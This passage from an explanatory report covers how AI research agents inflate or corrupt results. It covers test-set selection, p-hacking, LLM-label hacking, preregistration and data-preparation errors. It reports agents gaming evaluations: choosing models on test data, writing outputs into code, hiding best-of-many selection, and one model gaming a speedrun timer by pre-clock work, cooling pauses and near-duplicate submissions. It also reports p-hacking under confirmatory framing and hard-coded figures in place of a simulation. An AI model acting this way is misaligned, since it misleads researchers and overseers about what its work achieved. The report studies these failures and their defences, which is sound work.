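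The last test gave the clearest result. In both systems, a language model that can see the test scores picks which finished experiment to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five experiments from each, whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They recorded which experiment the system picked. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and let the system pick again. They ran 200 trials of each version.

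| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, inverted test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation, inverted test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have picked the same experiments both times. Instead, in half of the trials, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results. A careful person would suspect an error in any model that does badly on validation data but very well on test data.

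The inversion exaggerates the practical harm. Validation and test scores usually agree, so choosing by either one gives much the same model, and the reported score is too high by roughly the amounts in the first table. The fault is also easy to fix, because it comes from designing the two systems to pass test scores to the part that chooses the model. But readers of the paper see only the winning score, and when Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the papers, it did little better than guessing.

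### What newer agents do when they can see the score

The coding agents of 2026 write their own experiments and decide what to compare. *Automating ML for Science* began with a pilot study of 12 scientific tasks. The researchers gave an agent the original paper, code and data, including the test set, and asked it to improve the published score. In five tasks, the agent severely gamed the evaluation by reporting results on a favorable part of the test set, using test data to choose models or settings, changing the metric, or writing the final outputs directly into the code. The researchers do not assume bad intent, since many of the official repositories lacked a clear metric or a fixed data split.

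*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen, ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. After Owen removed selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

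In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, the goal is to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics chip. Claude Fable 5 started from the record program, which takes 1.98 seconds, and the scoring software measured a gain of 22 percent. Researchers then removed the changes that affected the measurement without making training faster, and timed Fable's best program 200 times. The real gain was 7.6 percent, which came from training on shrunken images at first and full-size ones later.

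Some of the removed changes moved work to before the clock started, or let the chip cool for a minute before a timed run. Fable also resubmitted its program to try to get a faster machine, since the machines differed slightly in speed. The scoring software pooled all timings of identical programs, which should have averaged out these differences. In one run, Fable got around this by submitting slightly different copies, so that each counted as a new program. It often used these methods after finishing its legitimate work and receiving an automatic message to keep improving. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the timing, but less persistently.

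The best score in a search can overstate how well the winning design performs, even when the agent hasn't gamed the score. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned parts of a neural network that solves a wave equation. Certain quantities should stay constant as the wave moves, so their drift measures the network's error. The agent evaluated 50 designs, training each one once from a single random starting point, and the lowest error was 0.00066. When the researchers retrained the winning design ten times from new starting points, the average error was 0.0016, and none of the ten runs matched the original.

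They also retrained a second design, chosen because it did best on a different measure of error. Its drift barely changed, from 0.00140 in the search to an average of 0.00142 after retraining. They hadn't chosen this design for its drift, so its low drift in the search owed little to luck. On average it did slightly better than the search's apparent winner, though the two sets of results overlap too much to show which design is better.

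The agent had still made a large improvement. The unmodified network had an average drift of 0.165 over ten trainings, about 103 times that of the winning design. Moloshnikov and colleagues also report a 325-fold improvement, about three times as large, because they compare the agent's luckiest run with a single poor run of the unmodified network. That run had a drift of 0.215, higher than in any of the ten repeats.

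### Sealing the test set

After a pilot, *Automating ML for Science* introduces a stricter testbed, Agent4Sci, with 20 benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. The agent being tested has 12 hours and eight graphics chips, and the separate scoring agent mentioned earlier holds the test set. A third agent reads the logs and code for signs of cheating.

Four agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, improved on the reproduced published results by an average of 10.4, 9.6, 6.8 and 4.4 percent, respectively. The auditor flagged no run. Auditors from three model families rechecked 40 of the runs and flagged none, but flagged all five gamed runs from the pilot. Besides sealing the test set, the researchers had repaired data splits, written missing training code and told the agents that using test data was forbidden, so comparing these runs with the pilot does not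 isolate the effect of sealing. The researchers add that their auditors may miss subtler faults, such as a self-serving reading of the task.

A sealed test set also does not stop people other than the agent from selecting the best results afterward. This selection does not affect the average gain of each Agent4Sci agent. But the finding that agents improved on all 20 benchmarks uses only the best test score from four agents on each benchmark. A lucky score cannot explain a gain of 64 percent on a power-grid task, but it might explain a gain of 1.1 percent on a protein task. Individually, the Opus agent scored below its starting model on two benchmarks and the GPT-5.4 agent on four. The researchers also wrote extra instructions that raised the Opus agent's average gain to 20.1 percent. They based these instructions on failures on the same benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the gain may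 not fully carry over to others.

Human researchers do not always keep the test set out of model selection either. CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting forest carbon, originally used the test set to pick which saved version of a model to report. When the Agent4Sci researchers picked by validation score instead, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, partly because they had to remove the validation data from the training data.

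A sealed test set becomes a second validation set if the agent, or the person running it, sees the scores and uses them to make further choices. A sealed set also measures performance only on data like its own. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) covers 446 runs in which coding agents followed the rules while tuning a model on data from 2006. On other data from that year, they raised the score by an average of 0.0280, and no run did worse than the starting code. On data from 2007, the average gain was 0.0092, about a third as large, and 33 runs did worse than the starting code. Keeping the best of three attempts added 0.0081 on the 2006 data but only 0.0022 on the 2007 data.

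The starting code scored slightly better on the 2007 data, so those data were not simply harder. The agents had adapted their models to one year, and a sealed test set from the same year would not have shown this. Some agents had broken the rules by training on the evaluation labels, but their models still beat the others on the 2007 data, perhaps because they had learned from more recent examples.

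### Rerunning the winner and counting the attempts

Rerunning the winning design takes little extra work and removes one kind of luck, as the wave-equation network shows. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a contest whose rules require such reruns. The AI company ran 18 models in 153 attempts at the nanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model to a prediction error of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent must run its training recipe eight times, with random seeds it cannot change. The average error must be below 3.27859, a stricter limit that leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect added such rules because models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

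That chance applies to a single claim, but an agent that submits 100 different recipes, each just short of the target, has about a 10 percent chance that at least one passes. Prime Intellect's ranking of the models also involves selection, because the company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart at that point, so the final ten-step gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is weak evidence that either model is better.

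Retraining removes luck from the random starting point, but not luck from the test cases. If the hospital retrained its winning model ten times and scored it on the same 1,000 patients, the average would still benefit from whatever made those patients easy for that design. The hospital would have to score the model on new patients to correct for this.

If new data are not available, the paper can at least report the number of attempts. For example, if an agent compared 100 models on 1,000 test items and their accuracies were near 80 percent, a reader can work out that luck inflates the best score by no more than about 3.2 points on average. The inflation is smaller if the attempts are correlated or the models really differ in quality, so a list of all 100 scores would be more useful than the count.

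Even the number of tries can be hard to define, because it is unclear whether to include a run that crashed or one that the agent repeated after fixing a bug. Fable's copies were a hundred chances at a lucky result, however many programs the software counted.

The figure of a hundred is an illustration, and one such campaign ran for about 60 rounds. A reviewer can use the execution log to count the attempts within a run, but not across separate runs.

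### When broad search is legitimate

An agent can adopt any of these remedies without trying fewer things. Search produces misleading results when the agent picks the winner using the same score that the paper reports. It is fine for an agent to compare ten thousand models on validation data if it uses the test set only once.

A log with many runs is not evidence of misconduct, and an auditor that treated repeated runs as suspicious would flag some of the most careful work. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds before running all eight. They also returned to ideas they had rejected, and removed parts of a recipe that no longer helped. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one seed, or mistook their own programming error for proof that the idea did not work.

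Search can even be the main source of an agent's success. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, run the test and explain any difference. The agent wrote a program to find short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. On a benchmark of 132 such proteins, the program averaged an AUROC of 0.842 and ran 11 times faster than STREME, a standard tool that averaged 0.803.

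Smith then ran a preregistered test of whether the scientific routine had helped. The test compared the agent with a much simpler method, which asks the same model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Seven of ten versions of the agent failed to beat the simpler method, and the full routine did worse than it at seven to eight times the cost. On held-out data, the best programs from the two methods scored within 0.002 of each other. Smith concludes that this kind of automated research is largely sampling and selection. This weakens the claim that the agent reasons like a scientist, but it doesn't make the DNA program less useful.

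Smith's comparison also shows why a new method and its rival should get a similar number of tries. Moloshnikov and colleagues followed this rule in a second task, recognizing handwritten digits, by letting every method evaluate 250 candidates per run. Over ten runs, the best candidates from random sampling reached 89.5 to 89.9 percent accuracy. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 91.2 to 92.8 percent, so its lead does not come from more tries. An agent based on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, reached 82.3 to 89.2 percent. Comparing it only with the original method, which reached 79.9 percent, would make it look clearly successful, even though random sampling did better with the same number of tries.

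## Do agents steer statistics towards a wanted answer?

P-hacking means varying a statistical analysis until it gives a wanted result, usually a significant one. It makes p-values misleading, much as picking the best of many test scores inflates a model's accuracy. The practice is much older than AI. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers make children eat more apples. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalyzed its data until it got a significant result. Journals retracted eighteen of the lab's papers, and its director, Brian Wansink, resigned.

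### Twenty tests and one false alarm

If an agent runs k independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and there is no real effect to find, each test has a 95 percent chance of giving no false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent threshold is 23 percent for five independent tests, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. Suppose a hospital asks whether a phone call after discharge keeps patients from coming back, and the calls do nothing. An agent that tests men, women, smokers, diabetics and sixteen other groups will probably find at least one in which the calls seem to work. Groups that overlap give similar results, so the true figure would be somewhat below 64 percent.

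The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false alarm drops back to 4.9 percent, but the agent will miss more real effects. Holm's method misses fewer than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) uses a Holm-corrected test as the benchmark for agents that decide whether a financial return is predictable.

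Either correction needs the true number of tests. If the agent ran twenty but reports three, a reader will correct for three and use a threshold of 0.0167. The chance that at least one of the twenty p-values falls below that threshold is 29 percent. If the agent reports only one test, the reader has no reason to correct.

Even a complete count of tests from the execution log may be too low. The agent in the minimum wage example may have run only one test, on teenagers, but it chose that group after looking at the data. Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value for such choices by replaying the agent many times. On data with no real effect, their agents reported a p-value below 0.05 in nearly every original analysis. After the correction, the false alarm rate was 4.2 percent when the design was fixed, 5.1 percent for open-ended agents and 5.9 percent on data from three real papers. The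 correction does not account for selection by the person running the agent.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined cases in which agents found an effect in data that contained none. In the vast majority of these cases, the agent had either tried several models and trusted the one with the most significant result, or misread a high p-value as strong evidence.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

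Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested what happens when an agent's instructions favor one answer. The hypothesis was that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries what the government should do about matters such as jobs, old age and health. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested the hypothesis on the same data. Their estimates varied widely, and only 8 of the 72 teams with a recorded verdict found support for it.

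The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each completed 20 independent runs under each of three sets of instructions. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, analyzed the data and wrote a conclusion.

The default instructions only stated the task. The biased version added that the agent was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favored tougher immigration laws. The addition had little effect. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be chance. The human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, although both groups reached the same number of supportive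 verdicts.

The confirmatory version asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly below zero | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
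| Verdicts supporting the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdict reversed, though its estimates hardly changed. A default run produced 53 estimates on average, and about a fifth were significantly negative, so a motivated author could quote roughly ten negative results without producing any new estimates.

A decision rule states in advance which estimates would count as support, for example at least four of six coefficients negative with p below 0.05. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to Claude Code avoiding such rules. Its plans contained fewer rules, and the number of conclusions that quoted one from the plan fell from ten to two. Judging by their counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. None of the 11 runs with a rule in the default condition supported the hypothesis, but at least six of the eight in the confirmatory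 condition did, so having a rule no longer did much to prevent a supportive conclusion. In one run, the agent decided afterward that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction counted as support. In another, it used a loose counting rule instead of the test its plan required, which was not significant.

Codex instead wrote slightly more rules. Some were easy to satisfy because a significant result for either of two measures of immigration was enough.

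Claude Code was arguably doing what it was told. The person who gives such an instruction knows about the selection, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can be misled. The study covers one research question, and the human teams never received the confirmatory instruction, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted it better. It does show that checking only the estimates would have missed the problem. Reading the final report may miss it too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which used agents to study how prior beliefs bias an analysis, many reports passed a methodological review despite the selective search behind them.

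### What it takes to make an agent p-hack

"Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?", a Stanford study by Asher and colleagues from February 2026, had the two agents analyze four published political science datasets with no effect or almost none, under increasing pressure to find one. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), when a user openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When the user instead described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger for research designs that left more choices open.

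In both studies, the request that worked described the selection as good practice. In the immigration study, asking for "defensible" approaches worked on Claude Code but not on Codex, whereas the Stanford wording worked on both. The Stanford agents also changed their estimates, which seems to conflict with the immigration study, but Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate in a run, and singling out one favorable estimate barely changes that total.

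Real users use such wording unintentionally. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. One user asked it to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping the readings from unfavorable days. The operators now audit finished sessions for exclusions made after the fact, searches across measures or time windows, and tests that someone extended after seeing the results. They do not report how often this happens.

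Pressure can also push a model toward too much doubt. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of statistical results and asked it to interpret them under one of four instructions: be neutral, be honest, be brutally critical, or search hard for anything significant. They collected 480 responses, 30 for each combination of instruction and type of data. A judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. The figures below show the share of responses that got the substance wrong.

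| Data | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Most of the responses behind the 100 percent figure refused to claim an effect but called the result a clean null when the sample was too small to rule an effect out, which is close to the opposite of p-hacking. Only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result as better than it was. A user who asks for harsh criticism to guard against false positives may lose a true finding, as happened in 29 of 30 responses. That instruction told the model to look only for weaknesses, so its one-sided reports were partly a result of following instructions. The model also received finished summaries and no data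 to reanalyze, so it could not search for a better p-value.

### Can agents choose the right test?

An agent can also reach a wrong p-value when nobody wants a particular answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates failures of ability, such as using an unsuitable method, from failures of integrity, such as p-hacking. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures ability with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a test, runs it in R, and reports a p-value and a decision. The reference answers come from rerunning the original experts' analyses.

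In one task, an agent must determine whether the number of mutations in a tumor is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few tumors with extreme values create a strong link in a linear regression, but a rank-based test, which limits their influence, shows none. An agent using GPT-5.4 noticed these values, ran the linear regression anyway and reported a discovery.

GPT-5.4 reached the right decision 92.9 percent of the time on the 203 easier tasks and 58.3 percent of the time on the 222 harder ones, which require a more specialized method or contain deliberately damaged data. Tossing a coin would give the right decision about half the time. GPT-5.4 got both the right decision and a roughly correct p-value in 64.7 percent of attempts on the easier tasks and 30.5 percent on the harder ones. The tolerance for the p-value is generous, since anything from about 0.002 to 0.038 passes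 if the reference value is 0.01.

Miao and colleagues then trained a small open model on synthetic tasks with known answers, giving 90 percent of the reward for the p-value and 10 percent for the decision. On the harder tasks, the trained model, Fisher-R1-14B, got the decision right 65.8 percent of the time and both the decision and the p-value right 33.0 percent of the time. They also inspected one attempt per task by a smaller version, which failed on 213 tasks. It specified the statistical model or study design wrongly in 78 of these and mishandled bad data in 65. None of the failures was purely a calculation error.

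These scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because P-Bench compares each p-value with the one from a single reference analysis, and other analyses may be equally defensible. Miao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the immigration study. Each task has only one hypothesis, so P-Bench cannot show whether an agent that tested twenty hypotheses would correct for multiple testing.

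### When the model produces the data

So far the data were fixed and the agent chose how to analyze them. In many studies, a language model also creates the data. For instance, it might label thousands of party manifestos as left-wing or right-wing on the economy so that a researcher can test whether two parties differ. The labels depend on the choice of model, prompt wording and settings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from these choices, whether or not anyone intended them. An auditor who examines only the statistical analysis will miss these errors because they come from the labeling.

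Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. With a reasonable but arbitrary choice of prompt, the conclusion was wrong for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the best models and 50 percent with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70 percent. Part of that is unavoidable, because a tiny change in the labels can move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051 and make a significant result non-significant. Human labels also contain mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreements.

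Deliberate manipulation is far easier. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one made it significant in the wrong direction in 68.3 percent. A researcher needs only a handful of paraphrased prompts to do this, and an agent can try them all in one session.

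Careful prompt writing does little to reduce the risk, since the choice of prompt explained less than 1 percent of its variation. Human labels help more. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false positive rate of around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections for the mixture brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

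### Registering the analysis in advance

The usual defense against p-hacking is preregistration. Before collecting data, the researcher files the hypothesis, exclusions and analysis plan with a public registry that records the date. This works because nobody can tune an analysis to data that do not exist yet. The protection disappears when a language model produces the data, because the researcher can generate the labels in an afternoon, pick the prompt that gives the wanted result and then register that prompt.

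Thomas and colleagues propose registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it in full, including the prompts, the settings and a rule for which future models qualify. The first qualifying model released afterward produces the labels used in the final analysis. In the ten months they studied, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

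They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the answer should be none. The second was whether people ate less on the second of two days, based on 100 pairs of food diaries in which intake was not generally lower on the second day. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a hack when a model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI or chose the second day in at least 53 percent of pairs. The next model failed to repeat the hack in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also registered an experiment on March 25, 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed to hack it.

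These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often configurations cross the threshold in general. Thomas and colleagues report 184 valid diary results, of which 44 (24 percent) crossed it. After a hack, the next model's result crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27 percent). Searching for a good configuration therefore gave almost no advantage over picking one at random, which is what preregistration should achieve. For the peer reviews, the rate was 12 percent overall and 26 percent after a hack, so some weaknesses did carry over from one model to the next.

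The 53 percent threshold is also very low, since a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31 percent of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small shifts, and state that a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59 percent. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a significant p-value.

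A researcher might try to defeat the protocol by choosing the configuration with the most promising history. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies, and at least 60 percent of the hacks still failed. A researcher could also file many registrations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every registration after a delay. Waiting for a better model is no substitute for the protocol, because four of the six models released after March 25 could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations.

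Preregistering for a future model protects only the data that model produces. The immigration surveys already exist, and a new model would analyze the same answers. A plan the agent writes during the run is also weak protection. All of Claude Code's runs included one, yet on average it ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its default plans implied. For existing data, someone other than the agent would have to set the plan before the agent opens the files. The plan would also need to include the decision rule, because that is where Claude Code's verdicts diverged from its estimates.

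## What goes wrong in preparing data and running simulations?

An agent can choose the right statistical test and report every attempt but still get the wrong number because it made a mistake before the statistical analysis. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analyzed the water balance of large river basins. The agent produced a polished figure with values within a few percent of the correct ones, but it had not weighted each grid cell by the share of it that is land. It made this mistake although it had a description of the data and its script had located the variable with the cell areas. The program gave no error message.

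Mistakes in data preparation are hard to see because that step isn't scored. A model that fails to learn gets a low accuracy, but a badly prepared table has the right columns, loads normally and leads to a plausible number.

### Typical faults

Every fault below could occur in the hospital study without stopping the code.

Suppose the prescriptions are in a separate table with one row per drug. If the agent joins it to the table of 10,000 stays, a stay with four drugs becomes four rows. If stays followed by a return have four drugs on average and the others have two, the joined table has 30,000 rows, and the share of rows showing a return rises from 50 to 67 percent.

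Databases often store a missing value as a number. Suppose 9 means "unknown" in the column for the number of earlier admissions, the true average is 1.5, and one value in ten is missing. An agent that reads the 9s as real counts gets an average of 2.25, which is plausible enough that the error could go unnoticed.

Units and dates cause similar problems. A 70-kilogram patient weighs 154 pounds, and 154 is also a possible weight in kilograms, so a unit error can go unnoticed. If a file puts the day first and the program expects the month first, the program reads March 4 as April 3 and moves a hospital admission by 30 days. Some climate models use a 360-day year, which can cause further date errors.

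An agent may also correctly exclude a group of patients, then accidentally restore them when it reloads the original file to add a column. Or it may define the group wrongly from the start, for example by selecting patients over 65 when the doctors wanted those aged 65 or over.

### Good plans and wrong code

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in a clinical analysis with a published answer. The data cover 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. They used the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, through a chat window, a coding tool and Cowork, the most autonomous of the three.

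In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received a general aim, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the remaining nine, it received a detailed plan, and one of these runs failed completely. The agent named the right statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, but its code was less reliable. The table shows the main faults in the analysis of how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters on a vision chart.

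| Fault | Runs affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes missing from the group | 7 of 9 with the agent's own plan | 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 |
| Effect of starting vision given per letter, not per five letters | 5 of 9 with the agent's own plan | Hazard ratio of 1.075 instead of 1.434 |
| Number of injections included in the model | All 8 completed runs with a supplied plan | Hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 in four runs, about 1.43 in the other four |
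| Follow-up time cut into too many intervals | 1 of 8 with a supplied plan | Concordance of 0.87 instead of 0.75 |

Wu and colleagues traced the missing eyes to a strict inequality, a mistake like writing "over 65" instead of "65 or over". The error hardly affected the main result. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years across the completed runs, so comparing it with the published figure would not have revealed the error.

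A hazard ratio of 1.434 means that eyes starting with five more letters reach the goal at a 43 percent higher rate. A ratio of 1.075 per letter describes the same effect, since 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44, but a doctor who expects the usual five-letter unit would think the effect was tiny.

More seriously, the agent copied the data layout from the supplied plan but did not follow its instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model. As the plan explained, an eye that takes longer to improve gets more injections in the meantime, so the count partly reflects the outcome. In half of the runs with this error, the hazard ratio was still close to the published value, so checking the ratio would have caught the error only half the time.

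The faults were also consistent. All six chat-window and coding-tool runs that started from a general aim lost the same 184 eyes, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the wrong group. The model gave the published figure of 5,978 when the researchers asked for it in a separate session, but it never checked its own count against that figure. With the supplied plan, which specified who belonged in the group, seven of eight runs got the count right.

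The two best plans the agent wrote itself led to some of the worst code, and the vaguest led to a correct group, though nine plans are too few to establish a pattern.

The published analysis used as the reference also had flaws. It assumed that each factor's effect stays constant over time, which was untrue for several factors, and it did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent did not test the first assumption in any of its original runs. When the researchers later told it to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned, so it may understate the problems an agent would have with raw hospital data.

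### Data that arrive late or twice

Many research databases keep growing, and a program that handles today's file correctly may fail on tomorrow's. If a network fault makes a hospital send Monday's 30 admissions twice, a program that adds every row it receives to a total will count 60.

*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tests this with 40 tasks in which an agent writes a program that updates a table whenever a new batch of data arrives. The agent can try its program on one fixed batch (a snapshot) and has up to three attempts. The benchmark then runs the finished program on the same records, but some arrive late, twice or out of order, and the program sometimes crashes halfway through a batch and has to restart. The final table must equal the one computed from the complete data in a single pass.

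Eleven models each wrote five programs per task, and 86 to 100 percent of each model's programs passed on the snapshot. Of those that passed, the share that later produced a wrong table without an error message was 7.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.7 percent for Claude Opus 5, 48.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79.2 percent for Mistral's Codestral. The first three models all scored 100 percent on the snapshot. Some programs had ordinary bugs and failed even when the batches came in perfect order. Without those programs and Codestral, the share still ranges from 7.0 to 57.6 percent across models.

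The instructions never mentioned late or repeated data, so the agents had to think of the problem themselves. Adding a warning helped in most of the versions Kothari tried. With one warning, Claude Sonnet 5's silent failures fell from 48.2 to 10.5 percent, but its crashes rose from 9 to 37 percent. That is still an improvement, because a crash is obvious at once, while a wrong total may go unnoticed for months. Four working engineers who tried five of the tasks also made mistakes, mostly with records in the wrong order, whereas the models had more trouble with duplicates. These problems can arise in a patient registry or a network of weather stations, where data keeps arriving, but not in an analysis of a single file that no longer changes.

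### Losing track in a long analysis

An analysis can change even when the data file doesn't. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns public data analysis notebooks into 68 long conversations with 2,225 requests in total, about 33 each. In one conversation, the user is looking for promising markets for Netflix. At request 18, the user changes the cutoff for a "long film" for that question only. At request 24, the user asks for the current top markets, but with the scores from request 12, before a penalty changed them. The agent's variables and files stay in place between requests, so it must track which version of each number is valid.

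Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, answered 48.5 percent of requests correctly on average, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.6 percent. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a conversation. Models were best at setting up an analysis and worst at returning to an earlier version of it. Taking more steps did not reliably improve accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower.

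Part of this fall occurs because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and an answer depends on 30 earlier steps, all 30 are right only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues also removed some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests, which made the task harder than it would be with a careful user who repeats them.

### Simulations that run but prove little

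Errors are even easier to miss in a simulation, because it can run to the end without representing the physics correctly. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), an agent set up 25 simulations of how crystal grains grow in copper. All 25 had valid input files and 19 finished with measurable growth, but only 15 met every physical criterion the researchers set beforehand.

Some agents skip the simulation. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes an agent that wrote a plausible program for a quantum physics problem. One stage of the program only repeated the warm-up. The agent's figures came from decay formulas with constants typed into the code, and some were wrong by orders of magnitude. The agents that invented data in the tests of 2025 systems made a similar substitution.

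Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of such cases in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks, gave each to eight agents and examined the code, data, logs and reports of all 800 runs.

In one run, an agent built on MiniMax M3 studied how to sort noisy pulses into classes by their waveform. The agent generated its own pulses with the formula

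V(t) = A · (exp(−t/τ₂) − exp(−t/τ₁)) + noise

where A sets the height of the pulse, τ₁ how fast it rises and τ₂ how slowly it fades. Each class had its own ranges for these numbers. A neural network that saw the noisy pulses was right 40 percent of the time. The agent then fitted the same formula, without the noise, to each pulse and gave the network the smooth curve. Accuracy rose to 68.8 percent, a gain of 28.8 points, which was exactly the gain in the original paper. The agent took the match as confirmation that this step matters most.

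The gain was almost certain to occur. A pulse's 200 noisy points are more than enough to estimate three numbers, so the fit averages out most of the noise and roughly recovers the A, τ₁ and τ₂ that the agent had used to simulate the pulse. Those numbers define the class, so the fit gives the network something close to the answer. With real pulses, nobody knows in advance that the formula is right. If two classes differ by a small bump that the formula cannot describe, fitting the formula will erase the difference. The exact match with the paper adds little evidence, because the agent chose the noise and the ranges itself, and other choices would have produced a different gain. A fair test would use real pulses, or at least pulses simulated with a different formula from the one being fitted.

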